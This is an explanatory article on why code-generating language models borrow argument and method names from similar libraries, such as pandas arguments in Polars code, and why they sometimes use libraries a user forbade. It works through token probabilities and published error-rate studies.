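# Why code-generating models borrow from similar APIs and break instructions not to use them

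## The two failures and the background needed to understand them

Large language models write computer programs from requests in ordinary language. Most of these programs use libraries, which are packages of code that other people have published. Two mistakes recur in this code. A model sometimes calls a little-known library with method names or arguments from a well-known one. It also sometimes uses a library, function or technique that the user has explicitly forbidden. Both mistakes can appear within a few lines of each other, and a reader can easily confuse the two.

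A constructed example helps to separate them. A user has a table of products and asks for code that sorts it by price, highest first. The code should use Polars, a Python library for working with tables, and should not use pandas, an older and better-known library for the same job. The model writes:

```python
df.sort("price", ascending=False)
```

Here `df` is the table, `sort` is the operation, and the brackets hold its arguments, the values passed to it. The second argument is wrong. The documented arguments of Polars' `sort` include `descending`, which is false by default, but not `ascending`. That name belongs to an argument of `sort_values`, the pandas sorting method, where it is true by default. The correct Polars line is `df.sort("price", descending=True)`. Python stops at the faulty line with a `TypeError`, as it does whenever a caller passes a named argument that the function doesn't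 accept. *Version 2.0*, the Polars guide to upgrading to that version, shows the same error for a different method and lists no change to the arguments of `sort`, so the line fails in the new version too.

The model has nevertheless kept the instruction about pandas. No line imports pandas and no pandas code runs; a word from the pandas vocabulary has merely ended up in a call to Polars. (Had the user asked for no pandas-style code, the verdict would be less clear. A good deal hangs on how a user words a prohibition.)

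In the opposite case, suppose the model writes `import pandas as pd`, loads the table with pandas and sorts it with `df.sort_values(by="price", ascending=False)`. That line has the same form as an example in the pandas documentation, and it runs. The user gets the products in the right order, but had ruled out using pandas. The program will fail at the import if the user's server doesn't have pandas installed. If the user's team has just decided to keep to one library, nothing fails, and somebody has to read the code to notice the breach.

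The four possible combinations look like this:

| What the model writes | Error about the library? | Breach of "do not use pandas"? | Does it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `df.sort("price", descending=True)` on a Polars table | No | No | Yes |
| `df.sort("price", ascending=False)` on a Polars table | Yes | No | No |
| `import pandas as pd`, then `df.sort_values("price", ascending=False)` on a pandas table | No | Yes | Yes, if pandas is present |
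| `import pandas as pd`, then `df.sort_values("price", descending=True)` on a pandas table | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row has the borrowing run the other way, with a Polars argument in a pandas call.

The code is wrong for a different reason in each failure. The developers of Polars decide which arguments `sort` takes, so `ascending` is wrong there whatever the user wants. The pandas line is wrong only because this user forbade pandas. Researchers therefore have to measure the two failures differently. They can find an error about a library by running the code or comparing each call with the documentation. To find a breach, they have to search the code for whatever the user's instruction forbids.

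Even that search can miss uses of pandas. Polars tables have a method `to_pandas()`, which converts them into pandas tables, so `df.to_pandas().sort_values("price", ascending=False)` uses pandas without any line that begins `import pandas`. Polars recommends `to_pandas()` in its upgrade guide for passing a table to the plotting library Seaborn. It is unclear from the instruction "do not use pandas" whether the user would object to a conversion for one chart.

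### Libraries, signatures and versions

A Python program must import a library to use it. After `import polars as pl`, everything that Polars offers is available under the prefix `pl`. The collection of names behind such a prefix is called a namespace, and it lets different libraries use the same name without collision. Both Polars and pandas have a type of object called a DataFrame, which QuantEcon's *Polars*, a chapter of an online programming course, describes as a two-dimensional object for storing related columns of data. In a program that imports both libraries, `pl.DataFrame` and `pd.DataFrame` are different types. However, programmers commonly store either kind of DataFrame under the short name `df`, which has no library prefix. The expression `df.sort(...)` therefore doesn't show which library will handle the call, because that depends on how an earlier line created `df`.

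A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of names it offers and the rules for using them. For each function, the API includes a signature: the function's name, its arguments and their order, and the value each argument takes if the caller leaves it out. A function that belongs to an object, as `sort` belongs to a table, is called a method. A call must match the signature's spelling exactly. A person can see that `ascending=False` means the same as `descending=True`, but Python does not treat the two argument names as interchangeable.

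Similar libraries differ in larger ways too. In pandas, every row has a label, and programmers select rows with `.loc`. Polars has no row labels and therefore no `.loc`, so Polars' *Coming from Pandas* tells new users to use `.select` and `.filter` instead. Other pandas habits still give the right answer in Polars, but more slowly than necessary. For example, pandas programmers often add columns through a chain of small functions, each of which takes the whole table and passes it on. Polars accepts code in that style, but has to run the steps one after another instead of in parallel.

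Both cases are instances of carry-over, which is the use of a name, argument or calling pattern from one library in code for another library or another version of the same library. The `.loc` case and `ascending=False` in the opening example are also invented calls, which are calls to a library, function or argument that does not exist in the library the model is writing for. Either can occur without the other. The slow chain of functions is carry-over but contains no invented call. If a model wrote `df.sort("price", highest_first=True)`, that would be an invented call with no evident source in another library.

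Libraries also change, and their developers number the versions. Under Polars's policy, a change that breaks existing programs raises the first number, such as from 1 to 2, and smaller changes raise the second or third. For example, the developers deprecated the `join_nulls` argument of the Polars method `join` in version 1.24, which means that they discouraged its use but still accepted it, and they removed it in version 2.0. *Pre-release of Polars 2.0* (Vink, 2026) shows the error that a program now gets for using `join_nulls`, with a note that the argument's new name is `nulls_equal`. A model that writes `join_nulls` for version 2.0 has produced an outdated call, which is a call that was valid in an earlier version but that the developers have since deprecated, changed or removed.

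An outdated call can fail silently. When Polars reads a data file without column headings, it generates column names. Before version 2.0, it named the first column `column_1`; from 2.0 on, according to the Polars upgrade guide, the name is `column_0`. Older code that selects `column_1` therefore still runs on a file with several columns, but it returns the second column instead of the first.

Such histories make it hard to say where a wrong name came from. In the opening example, the model wrote `sort` with the argument `ascending`. It may have taken `ascending` from the current pandas method `sort_values`, or it may have taken both names from older releases of pandas, which had a `sort` method with that argument. The whole line would also be valid in Apache Spark, a system for processing large data sets across many computers. Apache Spark's *pyspark.sql.DataFrame.sort* includes the example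 `df.sort("age", ascending=False)`. Similarly, `groupby` is the current name of a pandas method and an old Polars name for what is now `group_by`. A model that writes `groupby` for Polars may be borrowing from pandas or from an earlier Polars, and the code looks the same either way. To tell the sources apart, a researcher needs evidence from outside the code, such as what the model saw in training or how its output shifts when the prompt changes.

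The example is deliberately simple and should not be taken as typical of the newest models. In *Fluent, not native*, a post on the Polars blog, Nieuwdorp (2026) recalls that models often mixed the two APIs a year earlier, but found that a recent model rarely did.

### How a model writes a line of code

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one of them, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If *c* stands for the material that the model receives with the request and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the tokens of the code, the probability of the whole piece of code is the product of the probabilities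 at the separate steps:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

After writing `df.sort("price",`, a model might give `descending` a probability of 0.70, `ascending` 0.25, and all other tokens together 0.05. These figures are invented and treat each argument name as a single token. Software that always picks the most probable token would write the correct argument, `descending`, every time, while software that samples from these probabilities would write the wrong one about once in four attempts. If the two larger probabilities were swapped, always picking the most probable token would give the wrong argument every time. Once `ascending` is in the text, `=False` is the natural continuation because it puts the highest price first, so the rest of the line is consistent with the earlier mistake.

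No step in this procedure looks up the signature of `sort`. Many coding tools then run the program and give any error message back to the model for another attempt. This helps with `ascending`, which raises a `TypeError`, but not with a forbidden `import pandas` that runs without an error.

Small chances of error add up over a long program. If each call to a library had a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a program with 50 calls would contain at least one error about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). These figures are again made up, and real errors are unlikely to be independent, because once a model has misused a library, that misuse is part of the text it continues from.

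The probabilities come from training, which usually has two stages. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, including public code. Each prediction leads to small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token becomes more probable in similar contexts. Popular libraries have an advantage at this stage because more people publish code that uses them. *Polars for Pandas users*, from the BE/BI 103 a course notes, describes pandas as by far the most widely used Python package of its kind as of September 2025. Polars itself would probably not exist without pandas, according to O'Reilly's *Moving from Pandas to Polars*, a chapter of a handbook on Polars.

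After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably carry out requests. In the second stage, developers train it to follow instructions by showing it requests with good responses and by rewarding responses that human raters prefer or that pass automatic tests. If a test only compares the program's output with the right answer, a solution that uses pandas can pass even when the request prohibited pandas.

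### Learned knowledge, context and prohibitions

A trained model uses two sources when it writes code. The first is the knowledge stored in its weights, which research papers call parametric knowledge. The second is the context, which is everything the model receives with a request, including the user's instructions, any documentation, and existing code. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so if the Polars developers rename an argument after a model's training has ended, the model can get the new name only from the context.

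A knowledge conflict occurs when the context contradicts what a model has learned. Suppose a model has learned `join_nulls` from thousands of older programs, and the user pastes in the upgrade guide, where the name is `nulls_equal`. The model should follow the guide because it is newer, but nothing about how the model predicts tokens guarantees that it will. Both the guide and the old programs affect the probability of the next token, and the result depends on which has the stronger effect.

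A prohibition is an explicit instruction not to use a named library, function or technique. It also reaches the model as part of the context but, unlike the pasted guide, does not correct a mistaken belief. The model may have learned everything about pandas accurately, and the user still wants something else. A prohibition opposes the model's default, which is what the model writes for the task without an instruction to do otherwise. For many requests about tables in Python, that default may well be pandas. The probability that a model produces an item when nothing forbids it is the item's baseline probability, and a prohibition has to lower it. The token `pandas` is still available at every step of the program, with whatever probability the model assigns to it after reading the instruction, and the instruction itself has just put the word in the context.

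Carry-overs and broken prohibitions may thus both come from training habits that the context fails to override, or they may have separate causes. A model could write `ascending` because it has seen too little Polars code to learn the right name, but a lack of knowledge about pandas would not explain why it imports a library the user has just told it to avoid. A general tendency to ignore instructions would not explain this either, since models obey most prohibitions. The questions are which patterns models borrow, which prohibitions they break, how often they do each, and why those and not others.

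## Kinds of wrong library call and how often they occur

A library call can be wrong because the function doesn't exist, no longer exists, belongs to another part of the library, or does the wrong job. These categories describe the fault itself, while the term "carry-over" describes where the mistake came from. Most published counts classify mistakes only by fault, so they give a fair idea of how often library calls go wrong but a poor idea of how often borrowing is the cause.

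### Examples from the studies

*Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a paper on checking code that a model has moved from an old interface to a new one, includes a case of carry-over from Android. The model had to replace a call to `setAudioStreamType` with the newer `setAudioAttributes`, which takes an `AudioAttributes` object. To build that object, the model called `setStreamType` on `AudioAttributes.Builder`. The builder has no such method, but an older Android class, `AudioManager`, does. In the same patch, the model used `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, a constant that does not exist and, unlike `setStreamType`, has no visible source.

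Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, give examples of three more kinds, all from the import lines of Python programs:

- **Invented call:** `from openai import OpenAIGym`. OpenAI's Python library has no component called `OpenAIGym`.
- **Outdated call:** `import openai`, as the start of a program in an older style. Current programs create a client object instead, with `from openai import OpenAI`.
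- **Wrong import path:** `from langchain.chat_models import ChatOpenAI`. LangChain is a framework for building applications on top of language models. The component `ChatOpenAI` exists, but in a separate package called `langchain_openai`.

A call can also be valid but wrong for the task. Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, show a function that must find the point farthest from a reference point, which requires the length of a vector. The model used `np.abs`, from the numerical library NumPy, where the programmer had used `magnitude`. For the vector (3, −4), `np.abs` returns (3, 4), but the length is 5. Python raises no error at `np.abs` itself, because the function exists and accepts the input.

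The `ChatOpenAI` line fits more than one kind. Majdoub and colleagues count it as a wrong import path because the component exists and only its location is wrong. They attribute such errors to LangChain's frequent reorganisations, which break import paths that used to work. By that explanation, the line is also an outdated call. It is carry-over between versions too if the model learned the path from programs written for an earlier LangChain.

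Majdoub and colleagues class `OpenAIGym` as a hallucinated import, their term for something that exists nowhere. The model may have combined the names of two real libraries, since OpenAI once published a separate library called Gym, for training agents by trial and error. The term doesn't distinguish names formed this way from other nonexistent ones.

### Rates in ordinary code

Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models*, asked three models to list up to five useful methods for each of 2,397 classes in Java's standard library. Between 58.1 and 84.1 per cent of the recommended methods did not exist as described. The test was strict because a single wrong parameter type made an answer incorrect, and it covered every class, including obscure ones. Error rates were lower for popular methods. The models are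 now so old that the figures are only of historical interest.

Zhuo and colleagues took human-written Python and Java files from GitHub, hid either the name of a method or its arguments, and had models fill the gap. The first version of their study, from March 2025, covered two models that complete code inside an editor, StarCoder-7B and GitHub's Copilot. They annotated 3,892 misuses of methods and 2,560 of parameters by these models. A revision added Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and used 3,000 library functions in each language. In Python, Qwen2.5-Coder chose the same method as the human programmer 85.4 per cent of the time, StarCoder 75.6 per cent and Copilot 63.7 per cent. All three did worse in Java, at 61.2, 44.3 and 53.1 per cent respectively.

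Two annotators then sorted answers that differed from the programmer's. The table gives the results for Python, as percentages of the differing answers.

| Verdict | StarCoder, methods | Copilot, methods | Qwen2.5-Coder, methods | StarCoder, arguments | Copilot, arguments | Qwen2.5-Coder, arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 40.9 | 33.0 | 29.4 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 23.0 |
| Wrong intent | 30.4 | 25.0 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
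| Missing item | 3.0 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 25.4 |
| Redundancy | 5.3 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| Acceptable | 20.4 | 27.3 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 34.4 |

"Wrong intent" covers valid calls that do not suit the task, such as `np.abs` above. A missing item is usually a required argument, and a redundancy is a call or argument the program doesn't need. The last row shows that between a fifth and a third of the differing answers were fine.

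The percentages overstate how often a model goes wrong because they leave out every answer that matched the programmer's. If the annotated answers are typical of the rest, hallucinated methods made up about 4 per cent of all Qwen2.5-Coder's answers for Python methods (29.4 per cent of 14.6 per cent) and about 10 per cent of StarCoder's. The same calculation for Java gives roughly 10 and 19 per cent. Rates in everyday use are probably lower, because Zhuo and colleagues used each function at most once per file to keep common ones like `numpy.array` from dominating, and models presumably get the common ones right most often.

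The hallucination category also includes errors other than invented calls. In one example, from an Android program, the model wrote `R.array.navigation_main_menu_titles` instead of `R.array.navigation_main_titles`. Names of this form refer to lists that the project's developers define, so the error concerns the user's project rather than a library.

Zhuo and colleagues didn't include a category for outdated calls because they couldn't tell from a snippet of code which version of a library its author was using. Any outdated call in the sample must therefore have been put in another category or counted as acceptable.

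The same researchers tested a repair procedure, Dr.Fix, in which a model looks for a misuse, assigns it to a category, explains it and then proposes a correction. On a sample with 103 misused Python methods, GPT-4o restored the original method 71 times using Dr.Fix, compared with 31 times when simply asked to fix any misuse it found. It still restored 66 without the list of categories and the worked examples, so most of the gain came from working in stages, and knowing the possible kinds of error added little. GPT-4o was also less likely to find fault with correct code under Dr.Fix, accepting 84 per cent of correct snippets compared with only 3 per cent under the plain request.

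### Rates in fast-changing frameworks

Majdoub and colleagues studied a harder setting and found many more errors. They selected 100 public Python projects that use frameworks for building applications on language models, such as LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI. They used ChatGPT to turn each project into a written task, then had models including Mistral and DeepSeek write code for the tasks. Two annotators compared the imports in that code with the official documentation and the original project.

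Of the 100 files, 84 contained at least one library error, and the annotators counted 228 errors in all. Wrong import paths made up 40.8 per cent of the errors and appeared in 81 files. Another 34.6 per cent were missing imports, where the program uses a component it never imported. Invented imports accounted for 12.3 per cent, outdated ones for 7.5 per cent and unused ones for 4.8 per cent. Unused imports seldom stop a program, and a model can omit an import even when it otherwise uses the library correctly. Excluding both kinds would still leave at least 81 of the 84 faulty files, because those have wrong import paths.

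A newer model made the same kind of error. Majdoub and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, for a LangChain program that answers questions from a PDF file. The model wrote about 60 lines and chose the right components, but the program could not run because three of its import lines did not match the current version of LangChain. For example, it imported the PDF reader `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders`, although it had moved to `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

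The figure of 84 per cent applies only to the frameworks tested, which the researchers chose because their developers change them often. The researchers caution that the results may not hold for more stable libraries or other programming languages. Their second experiment, on 300 tasks from LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and two similar frameworks, found fewer errors than the 2.28 per file in the first sample. GPT-5 made 168 errors in 300 programs, or 0.56 per program, and Llama 3, the weakest of the five models, made 1.13.

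The second experiment tested a system designed to reduce these errors. One component lists the libraries a task needs and collects their current documentation. A second writes the code, and a third checks it against the documentation and the results of compiling it, then sends back corrections until the code passes or the system reaches a set limit. Compared with a single direct request, the system reduced library errors by 38.1 per cent for GPT-5, 41.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, 42.5 per cent for Qwen3, 48.1 per cent for Llama 3 and 54.6 per cent for Mistral. The share of correct programs rose from 81 to 85 per cent for GPT-5 and from 61 to 77 per cent for Llama 3. A program counted as correct if it compiled and used its libraries properly, whether or not it did what the user asked.

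The table sets the error counts from the first sample beside those of two models in the second experiment.

| Error | First sample (100 files) | GPT-5 alone (300 tasks) | GPT-5 with the system | Mistral alone (300 tasks) | Mistral with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong import path | 93 | 35 | 31 | 89 | 38 |
| Missing import | 79 | 29 | 22 | 38 | 28 |
| Invented import | 28 | 28 | 11 | 20 | 13 |
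| Outdated import | 17 | 49 | 31 | 102 | 40 |
| Unused import | 11 | 27 | 9 | 53 | 18 |
| Total | 228 | 168 | 104 | 302 | 137 |

In the first sample, wrong paths outnumbered outdated imports by more than five to one. In the second experiment, outdated imports were more common for every model except Llama 3, although the paper's discussion describes wrong paths as consistently the most frequent error. The tasks and models changed between the two experiments, which may explain part of the reversal. But a path that worked in an earlier version fits both labels, as `ChatOpenAI` shows, and a small change in how annotators label such paths could move dozens of errors from one row to the other. A safer conclusion, based on the two rows combined, is that models often import components from locations where they don't exist or no longer exist.

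Majdoub and colleagues also tested the system on DeepSeek-V3 with parts removed one at a time. The model made 196 errors on its own, 114 with the full system, and 177 with the system minus its documentation, so planning and checking alone reduced the count by only 19. This suggests many errors come from missing or obsolete information about the library rather than from slips in writing the code.

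### Whether anyone records the origin

None of these categories shows how much of the problem is carry-over. An annotator who marks a method as hallucinated has checked that it doesn't exist in the target library, but doesn't need to check whether it exists in a competing one. Zhuo and colleagues give the example of `MathTools.setCubic`, a Java method that does not exist. The next line calls `setQuintic` on a polynomial object, so the model may well have taken `setCubic` from the polynomial terms used in a neighbouring class. It may also have made the name up, and the annotation would be the same.

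In two other classifications, an argument borrowed from a similar API and an invented one could also fall under the same heading. *Hallucination Inspector* separates names that exist nowhere in an API from methods that the particular object lacks, because a checking tool has to detect the two in different ways. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an older scheme by Tian and colleagues, which divides errors into mapping, naming, resource and logic errors.

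Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, come closer to recording the origin. They reconstructed the public names and signatures in 29 versions of three Python libraries: PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. A program then looks up each name a model produces and sorts it into one of four groups:

- the correct name for the requested version
- a name that exists in that version but is not the one needed
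- a name that exists only in some other version
- a name that appears in no recorded version

When models got a function wrong, they most often chose another real function from the same library, which Cipollone and colleagues describe as confusion rather than fabrication. A persistent portion of the wrong arguments belonged to a different version. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the finding isn't limited to old systems. However, all of them worked without tools or time to reason before answering.

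This lookup provides evidence of carry-over between versions of a library but cannot detect it between libraries. If a model gives a PyTorch function an argument that TensorFlow, a rival library, has but PyTorch has never had, the program puts it in the last group, along with arguments that no library has ever had. To detect carry-over between libraries, researchers would also have to search the APIs of competing libraries. None of the studies above did so for methods or arguments, so the share of wrong calls due to carry-over remains unmeasured.

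### Invented packages and their possible sources

Package names are easier to trace than method names, because each programming language has a public registry where anyone can look up its packages. Python's main registry is PyPI, JavaScript's is npm and Rust's is crates.io. Researchers call it package hallucination when a model recommends a package that doesn't exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) extends the term to real packages from the wrong ecosystem, such as a JavaScript package in a Python program. A hallucination rate based on that definition includes both invented names and names borrowed from another language.

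In the best-known measurement, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models in 2024. According to *PackMonitor*'s summary, 19.7 per cent of the packages the models recommended did not exist, and there were 205,474 different invented names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study with the same questions and five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. For these models, between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of package mentions were invented. The 2024 averages were 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open-source models, so the improvement is mainly in open-source models.

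These rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a package name. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, programmers install PyYAML but write `import yaml`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many such imports as invented packages. When he corrected this and some smaller errors, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average Python rate for eight models, some of them very small, of 32.3 per cent without a correction for modules that come with Python and 24.7 per cent with it.

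Invented packages are a security risk because an attacker can register the name and wait for someone to install the package. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

The most direct attempt to trace invented names to other languages or platforms concerns Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) collected 48,494 references to crates in code from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, and could not match 22.23 per cent of them to a real crate. They then examined the invented names that occurred more than ten times, excluding those that were really modules, which are named sections inside a crate. Of these, 38.9 per cent also appeared in another language or platform. For example, `queryparser` comes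 from Python and `winuser` from the Windows programming interface.

That is the closest these studies come to measuring the rate of carry-over, but it has three weaknesses. It covers only frequent names, and the share among rare ones could be quite different. It concerns package names, whereas a model that borrows a method or an argument has usually picked the right package already. Finally, a match does not prove borrowing. Churilov puts the number of registered names at about 857,000 on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm, so many plausible combinations of English words are already in use. To show borrowing, Zheng and colleagues would need to show that invented names match other ecosystems more often than comparable names would by chance, and they report no such comparison.

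They also found that 45.47 per cent of all the invented crates were modules that the model had treated as separate crates. One cause is omission: a program that calls `HashMap::new` without importing `HashMap` from Rust's standard library counts as naming a crate that doesn't exist, although Majdoub and colleagues would have called this a missing import. Zheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may be applying the habits of Python, where packages and modules look much alike in import lines. If so, carry-over would explain many of these errors too, with models borrowing a pattern rather than a name.

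Some of the Rust errors may come from the software that extracted the names rather than from the models. Five of the ten most frequent invented names are `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`. Each is the name of an ordinary Rust type with a stray "t" in front, which looks more like an extraction fault than a mistake the models made five times. Model size also had little effect. The smallest version of Qwen2.5-Coder had a rate of 20.41 per cent and the largest, with 64 times as many weights, had a rate of 20.07 per cent. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models saw too little Rust in training for size to help, but a constant number of extraction errors would also make the rates more similar.

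All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which were one character away from a registered package. Different companies' models are unlikely to agree on a name by accident, so he proposes that they learned it from the same public texts, such as tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name. He also points to conventions that models extend too far. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service`, which look like installable packages but come only as part of the main Ember package. A model that treats one as a separate package has used a real name from the right library in the wrong place.

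An invented name can also come from the user. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that does not exist, and 16 complied. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a usage example and configuration options. The options were not in the prompt, so the model may well have borrowed them from real packages that do the same job.

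## How patterns from a familiar library enter code for an unfamiliar one

A model can write `import polars as pl` at the top of a program, use Polars correctly for twenty lines and then write `ascending=False`, which is pandas syntax. This can happen even when the model has correctly identified the library, because the probability of each token depends on all the text so far, and much of the text in a Polars program looks like text from a pandas program.

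### From a shared name to a borrowed argument

Suppose the model has written `df.sort("price",` and must now produce the name of the next argument. Most of the context, including a table stored as `df`, a column name in quotation marks, and a request to put the highest price first, fits pandas as well as Polars. The import line points to Polars, but it may be far above. Far more of the training code with these features used pandas than Polars, and in pandas `ascending=False` comes next. The resemblance to pandas code therefore raises the probability of `ascending`, while the import line and any other sign of Polars raise the probability of `descending`.

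Each token affects the ones after it, so a borrowed method name leads to more errors than a borrowed argument. If the model had begun with `df.sort_values(`, that name would point strongly to pandas, because Polars tables have no such method. The pandas arguments `by`, `ascending` and `inplace` would become more probable, as would later lines that treat the result as a pandas table.

A model can also copy a word from one argument name into another within the same call. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, which tests calls to Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. One task requires the Amazon function `complete_lifecycle_action`. CodeGemma-7B, a small Google model, named one argument `LifecycleHookToken` instead of `LifecycleActionToken`. It had already written the valid argument `LifecycleHookName`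 and probably repeated `Hook` from there.

The same tendency often produces correct code. Developers copy each other's conventions so that newcomers can guess how a library works. For example, tables in both pandas and Polars have methods named `head`, `join` and `describe`, so a model that had never seen `head` in Polars code could still write it correctly. Naming rules also help with obscure functions. One CloudAPIBench task has the comment "Get details of network resources for a global network", and the right function is `get_network_resources`, which a model could work out from the comment without having seen the function.

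CodeGemma-7B seems to have followed the same rule for a Microsoft function that gets "latest upgrade details" for a deployment. It invented a call to `get_latest_upgrade_details`, but Microsoft had named the function `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. A model that stopped guessing this way would also lose its correct guesses.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A toy calculation shows how much the resemblance can matter. Let *w* be the weight that a model in effect gives to pandas-like contexts when it fills the gap after `df.sort("price",`, and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to Polars-like ones. Suppose that `ascending` has a probability of 0.95 in pandas-like contexts and 0.02 in Polars-like ones. All these numbers are invented. Then:

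P(`ascending`) = 0.95*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*)

If *w* is 0.4, the probability of `ascending` is 0.38 + 0.012 = 0.392, so sampling would produce the wrong argument about two times in five. If *w* is 0.1, the probability is 0.095 + 0.018 = 0.113, or about one time in nine. If nearly all the remaining probability belongs to `descending`, always taking the most probable token would give `descending` at both weights, but `ascending` whenever *w* is above about 0.52.

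The weight itself depends on how common each library is and how well the visible text fits each one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, combines the two:

*w* ÷ (1 − *w*) = (amount of pandas code ÷ amount of Polars code) × (probability of the visible text in pandas code ÷ its probability in Polars code)

Suppose the training data contained 20 times as much pandas code as Polars code. If the visible text were 30 times as probable in Polars code as in pandas code, *w* would be 0.4, because 20 ÷ 30 equals 0.4 ÷ 0.6. For *w* to fall to 0.1, the text would have to be 180 times as probable in Polars code. An import line is strong evidence of which library the code uses, while the variable name `df` is very weak evidence.

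A model can also write `ascending` because it never properly learned the Polars name for this argument. Changing 0.02 to 0.5 represents this gap, since the model then guesses even when the context is plainly Polars. At *w* = 0.1, the probability of the error rises from 0.113 to 0.545, and clearer signs of Polars can't bring it below 0.5.

The formula can't predict how often real models make the error. A real model has no number *w* and no separate pandas and Polars parts. It has also learned from other libraries, such as Apache Spark, and may have learned the difference between the two argument names directly, from a page that warns pandas users about it. The formula covers only one gap in one line, treats the argument name as a single token, and ignores any reasoning or checking the model does before answering.

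Models may borrow from a library because they saw it more often in training, because its names look like those in the other library, or because the two libraries do the same job. People often conflate these explanations. All three conditions hold for pandas and Polars, so an error in Polars code can't show which explanation is correct.

### Frequency in training

CloudAPIBench provides the clearest figures on how a function's frequency relates to whether models call it correctly, although the models it tested date from 2024 and its results are now dated. It contains 622 short Python tasks. Each gives the model the necessary imports, some variables and a comment describing what the next call should do, and stops just before the call. Jain and colleagues counted a call as valid if its function name and arguments matched the documented signature. They estimated how common each function was by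 counting its name in relevant files from The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. Rare functions appeared at most 10 times, medium ones 11 to 100 times and common ones more than 100 times.

| Model | Valid calls, common functions (%) | Medium (%) | Rare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-2B | 79.5 | 26.7 | 4.5 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8 | 57.3 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2 | 70.0 | 34.8 |
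| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |

All of these models handled common functions well, but even GPT-4o failed on most rare ones. In 53 per cent of its failures on rare functions, GPT-4o named a function that does not exist. In another 34 per cent it misused the right function, and in the remaining 13 per cent it chose a different real function. About a third of all its calls for rare functions therefore used invented names.

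The comparison has some confounding factors. Many rare functions are new, so they may have been released after the model's training ended. Jain and colleagues balanced the number of required arguments within each group, which rules out one difference in difficulty, but rare functions could still have longer or less predictable names. The Stack v2 is also only a substitute for GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

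The study counted how often each target function appeared, but not how often similar, competing functions did. It shows that models make more errors when they have seen few examples of the right call, but not that those errors carry over from a popular similar function. Testing this would require two equally rare functions, only one of which has a well-known counterpart elsewhere.

Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B, a small model, the correct documentation for every task. The function's name alone raised the share of valid calls from 41.8 to 52.7 per cent, and adding a list of required and optional arguments raised it to 86.8 per cent. Much of the model's trouble therefore came from not knowing enough about the function, the kind of error that the toy calculation represents with 0.5 in place of 0.02.

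In a more realistic version, a search program found the documentation, using the model's first attempt at the call as the query. The researchers set the program to include the right page only half the time. The share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid rose from 38.6 to 47.9 per cent for rare functions but fell from 93.7 to 54.6 per cent for common ones. The wrong pages were the search program's closest matches to the query, so they tended to describe functions with similar names. The prompt also told the model to use the information as a reference. A page about a similar function often led GPT-4o to get a call wrong that it would otherwise have written correctly.

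Jain and colleagues avoided most of this harm by adding documentation only when the model seemed to need it. They retrieved a page if the function in the first attempt did not exist, or if the model had given any token of the function's name a probability below 0.8. GPT-4o then reached 94.2 per cent on common functions and 55.4 per cent on rare ones. The procedure fetched a page for 3 per cent of the common functions and 51 per cent of the rare ones.

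The rule works because the models tended to give lower probabilities to wrong names. It may help less with carry-over from a similar library. In a strongly pandas-like context, a model could give `ascending` a probability of 0.9, and `sort` is a real Polars method, so neither check would catch the error. The probability check also covers only the function's name, not its arguments.

### Familiar names with new meanings

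To test the effect of names, researchers can keep a familiar name and change what it does. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, did this with Python's built-in functions. Python lets a program exchange two of these, as in this example:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Normally `len` measures an object's length and `print` displays the object. The first line swaps the two, so `print` measures and `len` displays. The correct way to finish the function is therefore `len(print(x))`, not the usual `print(len(x))`.

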